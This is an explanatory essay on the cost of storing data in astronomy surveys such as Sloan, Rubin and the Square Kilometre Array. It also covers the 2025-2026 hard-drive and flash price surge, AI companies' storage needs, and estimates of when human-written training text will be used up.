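Astronomy data now seems to double less often than once a year. In *How Will Astronomy Archives Survive The Data Tsunami?*, Berriman and Groom (2011) counted 1 petabyte of public astronomy data, growing by half a petabyte a year. They cited a projection of 60 petabytes by 2020, which implies a doubling about every 18 months. Camera pixel counts grew more slowly. Rubin's camera has 27 times as many pixels as Sloan's and started work 27 years later, a doubling about every six years. Most of the growth in data came from using the cameras more. Sloan photographed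 the sky only in ideal conditions, and its planned 40 terabytes amounted to about 1,400 hours of imaging in five years.

A constant data rate makes storage easier to afford when disk prices are falling. If a survey adds the same amount of data each year and the price of disk halves every 14 months, as it did from 1990 to 2010, each year's new disks cost 55 percent as much as the previous year's. The total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.55), or about 2.2 times the first year's bill, however long the survey runs. If disk prices stay flat, ten years of disks cost ten times the first year's bill.

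Szalay, Gray and Vandenberg (2002), in *Petabyte Scale Data Mining*, used this reasoning to plan an imaginary survey that collected a petabyte a year. They estimated that gathering the data would cost $100 million and the software $25 million. A petabyte of disk cost about $2 million at the time, and they expected the price to fall to about $32,000 in six years. It took roughly twice that long, and by 2026 the price had risen somewhat above $32,000 again. The error hardly mattered, because even $2 million is small compared with the price of a telescope.

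A survey has to store more than raw images. *Where the Rubber Meets the Sky* (Gray and Szalay, 2004) describes a "data inflation paradox". A telescope might produce one terabyte of images a year, and its catalogue of stars and galaxies might be a tenth the size of the images. Each year the team improves its software, reprocesses every image since the start and publishes a new catalogue. The old catalogues have to stay available so that other scientists can check work based on them. After five years the catalogues total 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.5 terabytes, against 5 terabytes of images. The images grow in proportion to the number of years and the catalogues in proportion to its square, so the catalogues overtake the images in about year 20. If the team publishes ten data products of this size each year instead of one, they overtake the images in year 2.

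Gray and Szalay advised buying six times the storage you think you need. A factor of two allows for a second copy of everything, and a factor of three allows for reprocessing, when the old version, the new version and the files in between are all on disk together. The Sloan survey's data grew more than sixfold. Szalay (2012), in *The SDSS SkyServer and beyond*, reports that 10 terabytes of raw data became 120 terabytes of processed data, and that half a terabyte of catalogues became 35.

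### What a terabyte of sky costs

Sloan's original budget was $25 million, including about $20 million for the telescope and instruments. Szalay (2018), in *From SkyServer to SciServer*, puts the final cost of the whole survey at over $100 million. Rubin Observatory had completed $555 million of work on the part of its construction funded by the National Science Foundation by about autumn 2025. The other main part is the camera, for which NOIRLab, the centre that helps run the observatory, lists a projected $168 million.

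The Square Kilometre Array is a radio observatory under construction in South Africa and Australia. UKRI's *Construction starts on world's largest radio telescope network* puts the cost of building and running it from 2021 to 2030 at slightly under €2 billion.

| | Sloan | Rubin | Square Kilometre Array (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million (telescope and instruments, as budgeted) to over $100 million (whole survey) | About $720 million | Just under €2 billion |
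| Raw data rate | 8 megabytes a second | 10 to 20 terabytes a night | Up to 600 terabytes a second |
| Raw data in total | 10 to 40 terabytes | 30 to 60 petabytes | Mostly discarded |
| Archive | About 185 terabytes | 500 petabytes | About 700 petabytes a year |
| Cost per raw terabyte | $500,000 to $10 million | $12,000 to $24,000 | About 1 euro cent |
| Disk per terabyte | $2,000 (2002) | $40 (2026) | $40 (2026) |

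The range for Sloan is wide because published totals for its raw images differ. Some are forecasts, and some are for compressed files. For Rubin, 60 petabytes is the observatory's own total, at 20 terabytes a night. The 30-petabyte figure is the total for the same number of nights at 10 terabytes a night.

Creating a terabyte of raw images cost Sloan at least 250 times as much as a terabyte of disk, and it costs Rubin 300 to 600 times as much. The Sloan figure is too uncertain to tell whether creating images or storing them got cheaper faster. Both ratios are far higher than in genomics, where reading a genome costs at least 25 times as much as storing it.

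Storage costs more when everything derived from the images is included. Rubin Observatory expects to have 500 petabytes by the end of the survey. One copy on bare drives would cost about $20 million at 2026 prices. Three copies, with every drive replaced once, would cost $120 million, or a sixth of what the observatory cost to build. That is a serious expense, but planners could predict it.

### How Rubin filled its disks

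Rubin's planners didn't foresee how much storage space the processing would take. Each data release reprocesses all the images taken so far. Software calibrates every image, combines the images that overlap each patch of sky (called stacking), measures every object in the combined picture, and then returns to the individual images to measure how each object's brightness changed.

The observatory's programmers split this work into a very large number of small tasks. Each task writes its results to disk as files for the next task to read, so every step leaves files behind. This arrangement lets astronomers write and rearrange the steps without thinking about where the data are stored, and Slater calls the freedom to rearrange them "a huge win".

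The camera took its first images in April 2025. In December the team began processing 30,000 of them for a preview release, which Marshall (2026), in *Rubin Observatory on the Eve of the LSST*, describes as about 1 percent of the scale of the full survey. Slater compares it with what the team expects for the first full release, due in 2028:

| | Preview release | First full release (expected) |
|---|---|---|
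| Input images | 120 terabytes | 0.7 petabytes |
| Finished products | About 320 terabytes | 1.6 petabytes |
| Intermediate files | Over 7 petabytes | 47 petabytes |

So the intermediate files take up about 60 times as much space as the images that go in. Yang's estimate for the first full release is similar, at 50 petabytes. The largest item, at about 20 petabytes, is copies of the images that software has shifted and stretched onto a common grid for stacking. The team will delete all the intermediates once the release is finished and keep about 1.5 petabytes.

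The team once accidentally filled its storage cluster of about 30 petabytes, which stopped processing for more than a week. The preview's intermediates would have taken up only about a quarter of the cluster, so it was presumably holding a lot of other data. Making room was slow because deleting a few petabytes spread over so many files was much harder than the team had expected. Slater says that the developers had treated disk space as a "free" resource while they worked on their algorithms, and that they clearly can't do so anymore.

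Gray and Szalay's rule of six would have underestimated the storage Rubin needed for the preview. Six times the preview's input and finished products is 2.6 petabytes, but the intermediates alone took up 7 petabytes. The rule allows for one intermediate version of the data, while Rubin's software keeps the output of a long series of steps.

For the first full release, the team will divide the work among four computing centres in California, France and Britain. The Californian centre's share of the intermediates is about 18 petabytes, which would fit on a 30-petabyte cluster. But the centres will then have to exchange their results. Yang's team found that the hard part of this is keeping track of about a billion small files. The number of bytes hardly matters, and Yang calls GB/s "meaningless" in his slides. In tests, the database at the receiving end coped with 60,000 to 75,000 files an hour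 but began to fail at around 100,000. The finished products need only 20,000 to 25,000 an hour, so the system should keep up if the estimates are right. Moving the 500 million intermediate files at 60,000 an hour would take nearly a year, which is a good reason to delete them where they are.

Moving data is also a problem. Sloan's staff sent each night's observations on tape, by express courier, to a laboratory near Chicago (Schilling 2000, *Nature*). *Challenges for LSST scale data sets* (2011) predicted that astronomers would be able to keep Rubin's data on their own machines, because disks would be cheap and a petabyte would take only about ten days to download on a fast connection. But on that connection, downloading the final 15-petabyte catalogue would take more than four months, and downloading the full 500 petabytes would take almost 13 years. Astronomers will instead run their programs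 at the data centres.

### Why radio telescopes throw data away

A radio array produces so much data that its designers never planned to keep most of it. An optical camera adds up the light falling on each pixel for 15 or 30 seconds and records the total as one number. A radio antenna produces a voltage that varies with the incoming wave, and electronics have to measure that voltage at least twice per second for every hertz of bandwidth. A band one gigahertz wide therefore requires 2 billion measurements a second. At one byte per measurement, and with two polarisations to record, a single dish produces 4 gigabytes a second, equivalent to one Rubin image every two seconds.

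Almost all of this is noise from the receiver and its surroundings. To find the faint signal from the sky, a special-purpose computer called a correlator multiplies together the voltages from each pair of antennas and averages the result over a short time. The noise in one antenna is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it tends to average out, while the signal from the sky reaches both antennas and remains. Software then turns the averages into a picture.

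The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of antennas. The planned array has 197 dishes in South Africa and 131,072 small antennas in Australia (Science Times, 2021). The dishes make 19,306 pairs, which is manageable. The small antennas would make 8.6 billion, so engineers first add together the signals within groups of neighbouring antennas, then correlate the groups.

For a source that shines steadily, the averages keep nearly all the useful information in the voltages, so the array can discard the voltages at once. A second round of processing turns the averages into images and discards most of the averages too. Space Connect compares the load on this stage to more than a million simultaneous 4K video streams. At about 15 megabits a second each, that comes to nearly 2 terabytes a second, or 59 exabytes a year. The array would archive about 700 petabytes a year, or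 roughly one byte in every 80 that enter this stage.

Storing the original voltages would be far too expensive. The 2015 comparison of genomics with astronomy estimated that the antennas, in an earlier design, would produce up to 600 terabytes a second. At that rate, an array running all year would produce 19 zettabytes. The disks to hold that data would cost about $760 billion a year, compared with about $28 million for the 700 petabytes.

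Averaging smears out any burst of radio waves much shorter than the averaging time, and nobody can recover the burst from the averages. Gray, Szalay and colleagues (2002), in *Online Scientific Data Curation, Publication, and Archiving*, offer a rule for deciding what to keep. Scientists must preserve "ephemeral" data, which record something that won't happen again, but need not keep "stable" data, because someone can repeat the measurement or calculation later, probably better and more cheaply. A distant galaxy that shines steadily will look the same next year, so its voltages are stable data. Rubin is designed to detect things that change, such as exploding stars and moving asteroids, so its team keeps every image. Its intermediate files are stable because the team can make them again from the images.

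Whether the radio array's data cost more to create than to store depends on which data we count. If we count only the data that the array archives, the €2 billion, spread over ten years, comes to nearly €300 per terabyte, about seven or eight times the price of disk. If we count all the voltages, at 600 terabytes a second, it comes to about one cent per terabyte, thousands of times less than the price of disk. The first comparison is much more sensible, because stored voltages would add so little to the averages that more disks would do little for most of the array's science. It still assumes that the array gets built and works as planned. SKAO's *Our construction journey* lists seven dishes and 15,000 small antennas in place at the end of 2025.

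A telescope that discards data early needs less storage, but it has to process the data as it arrives. Rubin can keep images on disk until its processors catch up, whereas a radio array has nowhere to put the voltages if its correlator falls behind, and that part of the observation is lost. The array's designers therefore have to build enough computing power before it opens.

### Which step failed first

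For Sloan, the limit was computation, though programmers were scarcer than processors. The original budget had $2 million for software, but software, data processing and data management ended up costing about $30 million, close to a third of the total. Much astronomy software of the time needed a person to type commands, so the project had to write far more code than it expected before it could process millions of images automatically. Storage got easier as the project ran late. Sloan had planned to finish in 2000 but finished in 2008. If disk capacity doubled every 13 months, which is Szalay's figure, it grew about 170-fold in those eight years.

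Rubin's first failure was in storage for temporary files, but it seems to have plenty of processor time. The preview took 3 million core-hours, or 100 hours on one core for each image. At that rate, the roughly 175,000 images in the first full release would need fewer than 4,000 cores for 200 days, which is a modest cluster by current standards.

Storage limited Rubin's processing during the week when the cluster was full, but adding more storage is cheap. Bare drives for 47 petabytes cost about $2 million, and even if a working cluster costs five times that, the total is between 1 and 2 percent of the observatory's cost. Getting twice as many images would take a second observatory or another ten years.

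The problem will grow because each year's release reprocesses all the earlier images. If the intermediate files keep growing in proportion to the input, the release that covers all ten years will need about 470 petabytes of temporary space, nearly as much as the survey's permanent archive. The team could buy the disks or rewrite the software to delete files as it runs. It had not decided by June 2026, when Slater ended his talk by asking other projects how to reduce the load on storage.

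## The disk and flash shortage of 2025 and 2026

Rubin's engineers could solve their shortage of disk space for a small fraction of the observatory's cost, because disks had become cheap over several decades. Prices began to rise in 2025, and within about a year the price of a large hard drive had more than doubled and that of a flash drive of the same capacity had risen more than sixfold. This is the strongest current evidence that storage can be scarce. AI companies helped cause the shortage, but apparently more by running models than by training them. Training text takes up so little space that its storage cost hardly matters, though this is less clear for video.

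### How much prices rose

A hard drive records data on spinning magnetic disks, while a flash drive uses chips, which are much faster but cost more per byte. The most striking prices for both come from VDURA, which sells storage systems, and appear in Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* (2026). A 30-terabyte hard drive rose from $495 in the third quarter of 2025 to $1,216 in August 2026. A 30-terabyte flash drive for data centres rose from $3,460 to $22,600 in about the same period.

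VDURA sells systems that combine flash with disks, so it benefits if customers think flash alone is too expensive. It has also revised its record of past prices. In January it put the price of the flash drive at $10,950, and in June it raised that figure to $17,500.

As a rough check, surveys by the market research firm TrendForce found that contract prices for flash of all kinds nearly doubled, rising 70 to 75 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 10 to 15 percent in the third. Doubling VDURA's original January price gives a little under $22,000, close to the August price. Doubling the revised January price gives almost $35,000, which is far too high. The August price is therefore plausible, but VDURA's revised account of how the price reached that level is harder to believe.

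For disks, the best check is what the manufacturers earn. Western Digital, one of the two largest, took in $2.82 billion on 204 exabytes in the quarter to October 2025, according to *Earnings call transcript*. (An exabyte is a million terabytes.) That is about $13.80 per terabyte. A year later its average price was 28 percent higher, as 鲍 reported in *西部数据电话会*, an account of the company's October 2026 earnings call. The prices per terabyte compare as follows:

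| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash drive, VDURA (third quarter of 2025 to August 2026) | $115 | $753 | 6.5 times |
| Hard drive, VDURA (same period) | $16.50 | $40.50 | 2.5 times |
| Hard drive in a shop (November 2024 to November 2026) | $12.50 | $27.50 | 2.2 times |
| Western Digital's average (autumn 2025 to autumn 2026) | $13.80 | $17.70 | 1.3 times |

The shop price comes from *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad* (Kretzschmar, 2026), which compares sale prices for the same 20-terabyte drive at the same store. Kretzschmar had paid $18 per terabyte in 2018, less than the 2026 price.

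Western Digital's average rose least, probably because most of its output goes to huge cloud companies with long-term contracts. A buyer without a contract pays the spot price (the price for immediate delivery), which may be even higher than VDURA's $1,216. Even large customers pay extra for drives beyond their original orders. In July 2026 Seagate, the other large disk maker, told investors that customers were paying above the contract price for additional drives, as 龙 reported in *希捷电话会*. The price of one more drive is the relevant one for finding the binding constraint, so VDURA's figure is a better guide than the average.

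By December 2026 the disk and flash markets had diverged, and disks were still scarce. Both makers had told investors earlier in the year that they had sold their data-centre output through 2027. In October Seagate said it had allocated most of its supply through 2028 and some into 2030 (鲍, 2026, *希捷电话会*).

Spot prices for flash fell by more than 20 percent, and TrendForce cut its forecast for the fourth-quarter rise in contract prices to between 8 and 13 percent. Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects contract prices to start falling in the first quarter of 2027. TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) gives the second quarter instead. IT之家's *TrendForce数据* (2026) reports that long-term contracts already cover half of the flash supply for 2027, so buyers may not all benefit at once.

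### Why disk makers aren't building more drives

Disks became more expensive mainly because their makers could charge more. Seagate (2026) reported 48 percent more revenue in the quarter to July 2026 than a year earlier, while its production costs rose only 13 percent. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 37 to 52 percent. Western Digital's rose from 41 to 54 percent, according to *WD Reports Fiscal Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2026 Financial Results* (2026).

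Despite such margins, Seagate plans to keep capital spending at 4 to 6 percent of revenue and not to increase the number of drives it makes. It expects to increase the total storage capacity it ships by about 25 percent a year by fitting more data onto each disk. Western Digital has the same policy, and both companies have good reason to fear a glut. Toshiba, the third maker, does plan to expand.

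Western Digital's sales volumes don't suggest a surge in the amount of data stored. Its revenue rose 55 percent in the year to October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Western Digital Posts 55% Fiscal First-Quarter Revenue Growth* (2026). With prices up 28 percent, that implies it sold about 21 percent more capacity, slightly less than the 23 percent growth of the year before. Customers may well have wanted more than they could get. But supply grew at an ordinary rate while demand grew faster, and the makers could relieve the resulting shortage over a few years if they chose to.

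Flash makers are expanding faster. TrendForce expects them to raise capital spending by 27 percent in 2027, to $29.9 billion, and to increase supply by 25 to 30 percent. This is partly why it expects prices to fall.

### What AI companies store

An AI company most obviously needs storage for training data, including copies of web pages and video. It usually keeps the raw files as well as the cleaned version, because a better filter might later recover useful data that the current one removed.

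The company also saves the state of a model during training, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. A common training method keeps two running averages for each parameter. At four bytes for each parameter and each average, one saved state of a trillion-parameter model takes 12 terabytes. A thousand saved states would fill 400 drives of 30 terabytes each, which would cost about $490,000 for disks or $9 million for flash.

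Text logs of user prompts and model responses take up little storage. A service that handled 10 trillion tokens a day would write 40 terabytes of text a day, enough to fill one and a third drives. Logs grow when models work as agents that open files, take screenshots and save intermediate results.

Running a model takes far more space per token than storing text. As a language model processes a conversation, it stores a set of numbers for each token, which it uses to generate later tokens. These numbers make up the KV cache, short for "keys" and "values". In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the cache takes about 330 kilobytes per token, or 80,000 times as much as the four bytes of text. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would need 33 gigabytes. Newer designs shrink the cache, but an agent that runs for hours can still build up a very large one.

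The cache is fastest to use in the memory next to the processor, but that memory is small and expensive. If a user stops typing for ten minutes, the operator can free the memory for someone else by deleting the cache and recalculating it later, or by moving it to a flash drive. Flash therefore often substitutes for computation, and when it gets too expensive, the operator can store less and recalculate more.

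TrendForce attributes the flash market's growth in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to these caches and to retrieval databases, collections of documents that a model searches while it works. The five largest publicly listed flash makers took in $86 billion that quarter, compared with less than $9 billion for Seagate and Western Digital together. Phones and laptops accounted for part of the flash revenue, but consumer demand was falling.

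The cause of the demand for disks is less clear, because most explanations come from companies that sell them. According to Barchart's *WDC Q1 Deep Dive*, Western Digital's managers cite the shift from training models to running them, because models in use generate more data that customers want to keep. They also mention orders from AI laboratories and from makers of self-driving cars in Asia. These explanations are plausible, but disk makers have so far given investors few numbers to support them.

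The AI videos Seagate cited to investors in October 2025 would fill only a tiny fraction of the storage it ships. Seagate said that a one-minute AI video can be 20,000 times the size of a 1,000-word text file, and that users of one Google tool had made 275 million videos in five months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Seagate Is Up 4.7% After Earnings* (2025). A 1,000-word file is about 5 kilobytes, so a minute of video would be about 107 megabytes. Even if every video lasted a full minute, they would total about 29 petabytes and fit on 1,000 drives. Seagate shipped 220 exabytes in one quarter of 2026, about 7,500 times as much.

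### What it costs to store training data

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there are 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. At four bytes per token, that text would take up 1.2 petabytes and fit on 40 of the 30-terabyte drives. The drives for one copy would cost $49,000 at the August 2026 price. Seagate ships 1.2 petabytes of capacity every 43 seconds.

Leading laboratories rarely publish what their training runs cost, but a rough estimate can start from the formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on all 300 trillion tokens once takes 1.8 × 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a laboratory gets 40 percent of that speed and pays $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $250 million. Training a model with a trillion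 parameters on the same tokens would cost ten times as much.

Suppose the laboratory stores one exabyte of video. That would be about 500 million hours, based on the 2015 projection for YouTube, or 54 trillion tokens at Villalobos and colleagues' rate of 30 tokens a second.

| | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.2 petabytes | 1 exabyte |
| Training tokens | 300 trillion | 54 trillion |
| 30-terabyte drives | 40 | 33,000 |
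| One copy on disk | $49,000 | $41 million |
| One copy on flash | $900,000 | $750 million |
| Training a 100-billion-parameter model on it once | $250 million | $45 million |

Storing one copy of the text on disk costs about one five-thousandth as much as the training run. That figure covers only bare drives. A working system costs more, but still little compared with the run. VDURA prices a 25-petabyte all-flash system at $51.6 million, so the share needed to hold the text would cost about $2.5 million, or 1 percent of the cost of the run.

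A laboratory wouldn't need flash to read the text quickly, either. Reading 1.2 petabytes over 90 days requires about 150 megabytes a second, a rate a single modern hard drive can sustain if it reads the data in order.

Storing the video costs nearly as much as training on it, but this depends heavily on the crude figure of 30 tokens per second of video. If a model needs 300, training costs ten times as much, and storage falls to about 9 percent of the training cost. The drives also last for several years and many training runs. A large customer paying Western Digital's average price would spend about $18 million on them instead of $41 million. Even so, disks are a significant expense for a company that trains on video.

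A laboratory could save space by storing smaller versions of its videos, because most of the bytes in a video file record fine detail that a model reading 30 tokens a second never receives. The laboratory might want that detail back, though, when its methods improve.

Filming new video would be much more expensive than storing it. An hour of video takes up about 2 gigabytes, or 8 cents' worth of disk. Paying someone to hold the camera, even at $10 an hour, would cost over 100 times as much. A laboratory that uses existing video avoids the cost of filming, so storage makes up a much larger share of its costs.

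### Does the shortage slow AI down?

Very good evidence shows that storage is expensive. Prices rose, although by different amounts, in figures from a vendor, a market researcher, a shopper and the manufacturers' accounts.

There is less evidence that the shortage delays projects. Manufacturers gave data centres priority, which left other buyers short of ordinary hard drives, according to TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026). A university or small company without a contract may therefore have to wait or pay much more. The largest AI companies are less likely to face this because their suppliers reserve drives for them years ahead. There doesn't seem to be a public example of one postponing a model because it lacked disks.

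Chinese cloud companies cut their flash drive orders for 2027, which is some evidence against storage being the main limit. TrendForce attributes the cuts partly to a shortage of AI processors, along with large inventories and fierce price competition. A company short of processors has less use for more flash drives, so processors were probably the tighter constraint for these companies.

A shortage could still limit what models can do by using up money that would otherwise buy processors. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that flash and DRAM will take 47 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while total spending rises by half. If so, the money left for everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 9 percent in 2027.

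That would be a serious squeeze, but much of it would come from DRAM, the fast memory that holds data while a processor works on it. DRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so it counts as part of computation rather than storage. TrendForce also made the forecast in August, before it predicted that flash prices would fall.

Expensive flash could affect training more directly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it towards the attempts that score well. The model has to run for a long time to produce those attempts, so anything that raises the cost of running models also raises the cost of creating this training data.

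## Human-written text: how much there is and how fast it is used

Text takes up so little disk space that a laboratory could keep a copy of every public web page worth training on. But training sets have been growing much faster than the web. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues estimated that if these trends continued, the largest models would use all the good public text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate. By late 2026, the largest training sets that developers had disclosed came to about an eighth of the estimated stock, but the companies with the most computing power don't disclose theirs.

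### Counting the web

Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index, the collection of pages its search engine can return. They chose 100 words, measured how common each one was in a large sample of web text, and looked up how many results Google reported for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 300 million results, the index should hold about 300 billion pages. The estimates varied widely from word to word, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95 percent range of 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

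The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At 4 bytes per token, 250 billion such pages contain about 440 trillion tokens. The team's simulation, which allowed for the uncertainty in each number, estimated 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

The page count is the weakest part of the estimate. The team used the result counts that Google gives to programmers, which are about twice as high as the ones on its website. The same method suggests that Google's index has hardly grown in a decade, which is odd because people keep publishing. Google may be dropping old pages as it adds new ones, and between 2 and 16 percent of links break each year. The team settled on growth of 0 to 10 percent a year.

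A separate estimate is based on the number of internet users and their activity on the big platforms. By this estimate, people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion in total so far. Much of that text is on closed platforms that search engines can't reach, so the total is an upper limit for the indexed web.

### From raw text to usable text

A lot of web text is duplicated or worthless for training. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that between 10 and 40 percent of it is usable once duplicates are removed. In one experiment they relied on, a model learned best from the top 10 percent of the raw text, and adding the rest seemed no better than repeating that 10 percent. Other researchers kept more and still got good results.

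They then adjusted for repetition, because a model can learn more from a second or third pass over the same text. In their summary of the work, repetition multiplies the value of the stock by two to five. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.2 ≈ 330 trillion tokens,

which is close to the published effective stock of 300 trillion. The 90 percent range is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

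The estimate of 300 trillion tokens counts about 100 trillion distinct usable tokens roughly three times each. One copy of the distinct tokens would take up about 0.4 petabytes.

The first version of the paper, from 2022, estimated the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that models would use all of it by 2024. The team had assumed that good training data was a roughly even mix of web text and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, and curated sources are scarce. In 2023 other researchers showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models could train on the same text several times without much harm raised it by another factor of two to five. Together, these changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion.

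The 2022 forecast was about right on demand, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, but it was wrong about supply. Better filtering could raise the supply estimate again, though there is less room for improvement this time. If all web text became usable instead of a fifth of it, the stock would grow fivefold, and models would use up the difference in about two years at recent growth rates.

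### When the text runs out

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and gave each equal weight. One projection simply extended the past. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. The other started from a forecast of computing power, which allowed for limits on how much companies could spend. With 20 tokens per parameter, the formula C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/20, so the best dataset size is

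D = √(20C/6).

The combined projection crosses the stock of human-written text in 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. A training run would then use about 5 × 10^28 operations, which corresponds to 410 trillion tokens under the formula. This is above 300 trillion because the web keeps growing until then.

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. By the square-root rule, training data should grow about 2.1-fold a year. Starting from 15 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest training set would reach 32 trillion in 2025, 66 trillion in 2026, 139 trillion in 2027 and 292 trillion in 2028.

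If S is the stock in trillions of tokens and g is the yearly growth factor, the stock will be fully used in ln(S/15)/ln(g) years. The table shows how this time varies with S and g. The highest growth factor, 3.7, is Epoch AI's figure for language datasets, and 1.5 represents a marked slowdown.

| Effective stock | Growth of 1.5 a year | Growth of 2.1 a year | Growth of 3.7 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
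| 100 trillion | 4.7 years after 2024 | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 300 trillion | 7.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 1,000 trillion | 10.4 years | 5.7 years | 3.2 years |

If training sets grow 2.1-fold a year, a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text moves the date it runs out by only about three years. The twofold difference between Google's own result counts moves it by less than a year. A forecast built on such rough numbers can therefore still be useful, but the date depends heavily on whether training sets keep growing at the same pace.

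The stock of text also runs out sooner if companies train smaller models on more data, which makes the models cheaper to run. If a company uses k times the usual number of tokens per parameter and keeps its compute fixed, the dataset grows by a factor of √k and the model shrinks by the same factor. At five times the usual ratio, the company needs 2.2 times as much text, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock runs out in 2027, about a year earlier. At a hundred times the ratio, it needs ten times as much text, and their estimate is 2025, three years earlier.

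The 2025 date was based on the assumption that companies would train their very largest models this way, which they don't seem to have done. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had about ten times the usual ratio of training data to parameters, but the 405-billion-parameter version had only twice the usual ratio.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers' own figures offer a check on the forecast. In the table below, sizes up to August 2025 come from Epoch AI's list of models, and later sizes come from the developers' reports: *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

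| Model | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion, including images |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | About 31 trillion, including images |
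| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 8.2 trillion |

The simple forecast for 2025 was 32 trillion tokens, close to the 30 trillion and 36 trillion in the largest disclosed datasets. Its forecast for 2026 was 66 trillion, twice the largest 2026 figure in the table. Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, may have exceeded the 2025 record. According to The Decoder, Alibaba described it as having considerably more training data than its predecessor, but without a specific figure.

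If growth resumes from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026 at a factor of 2.1 a year, the largest disclosed training set would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2029. DeepSeek's own datasets grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year between V3 and V4, and at that slower pace the largest set would reach 300 trillion in late 2030. Both dates fall within the original range of 2026 to 2032.

These totals overstate how much human writing the models were trained on, because they include text written by models. *A.X K2 Technical Report* lists synthetic data among its sources, some of it from stronger open models. The open data behind *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a family of models, comes to about 21.6 terabytes, of which only 5.3 are web and question-answering text. Most of the rest is worked mathematics, code reasoning, rewrites and planning exercises. A laboratory might choose such material because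 it teaches reasoning better or because good human text is running short, and the totals don't show which.

Token counts aren't strictly comparable either. *Motif 3* uses a custom system for splitting text into tokens that fits more text into each one, so its 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion in other recent systems.

### What closed laboratories don't reveal

Nearly all the models in the table have downloadable weights, and their developers had much less computing power than the leading closed laboratories. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so its pretraining took about 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a closed model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 50 times as many.

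If all the compute went into pretraining, which is unlikely, the formula implies that a run of that size would need 41 trillion tokens at the usual ratio and about 90 trillion at five times that ratio. By this estimate, a leading laboratory could already have used between a seventh and a third of the effective stock, and larger runs since then would have used more. The formula only estimates how much text the laboratory would want to use, and xAI hasn't said how much it did use.

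Estimates for individual closed models are poor. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated from compute that GPT-4's dataset was probably around 13 trillion tokens, while Epoch AI's list gives 4.9 trillion. The list also gives 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and 23 trillion for a smaller model released the same day. If correct, the 150 trillion figure would make that training set by far the largest known. But both figures for the 2025 models seem to have been derived from compute estimates, so they are weak evidence of how much text OpenAI used.

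Even open developers reveal little about their pretraining data besides its total size. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models, all with at least downloadable weights, against 24 questions about pretraining. Documentation for 37 of the 41 gave the size of the dataset, but only three gave an adequate breakdown by subject and two by language. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases, and it describes V4's pretraining sources only as public data and licensed data. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much of the web a model was trained on, or how many times it was trained on the same page.

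### Permission and price

Some text on the web is not available to AI laboratories. Website owners can publish a file that asks AI companies' crawlers (programs that copy web pages) to stay away, or they can block the crawlers outright. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) cites evidence that such blocking rose sharply in mid-2023, as people became aware that companies were training on their writing. Blocking doesn't affect copies that a company already has, so it mostly cuts off new text and hurts a new laboratory more than one that copied the web in 2022.

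Laboratories that want clear permission to use their training text have far less of it. The Common Pile contains 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. At four bytes per token, that is 2 trillion tokens, about 2 percent of the distinct usable text on the web. Other openly licensed text surely exists, but a developer using only this collection would have an eighth as much text as Meta used in 2024.

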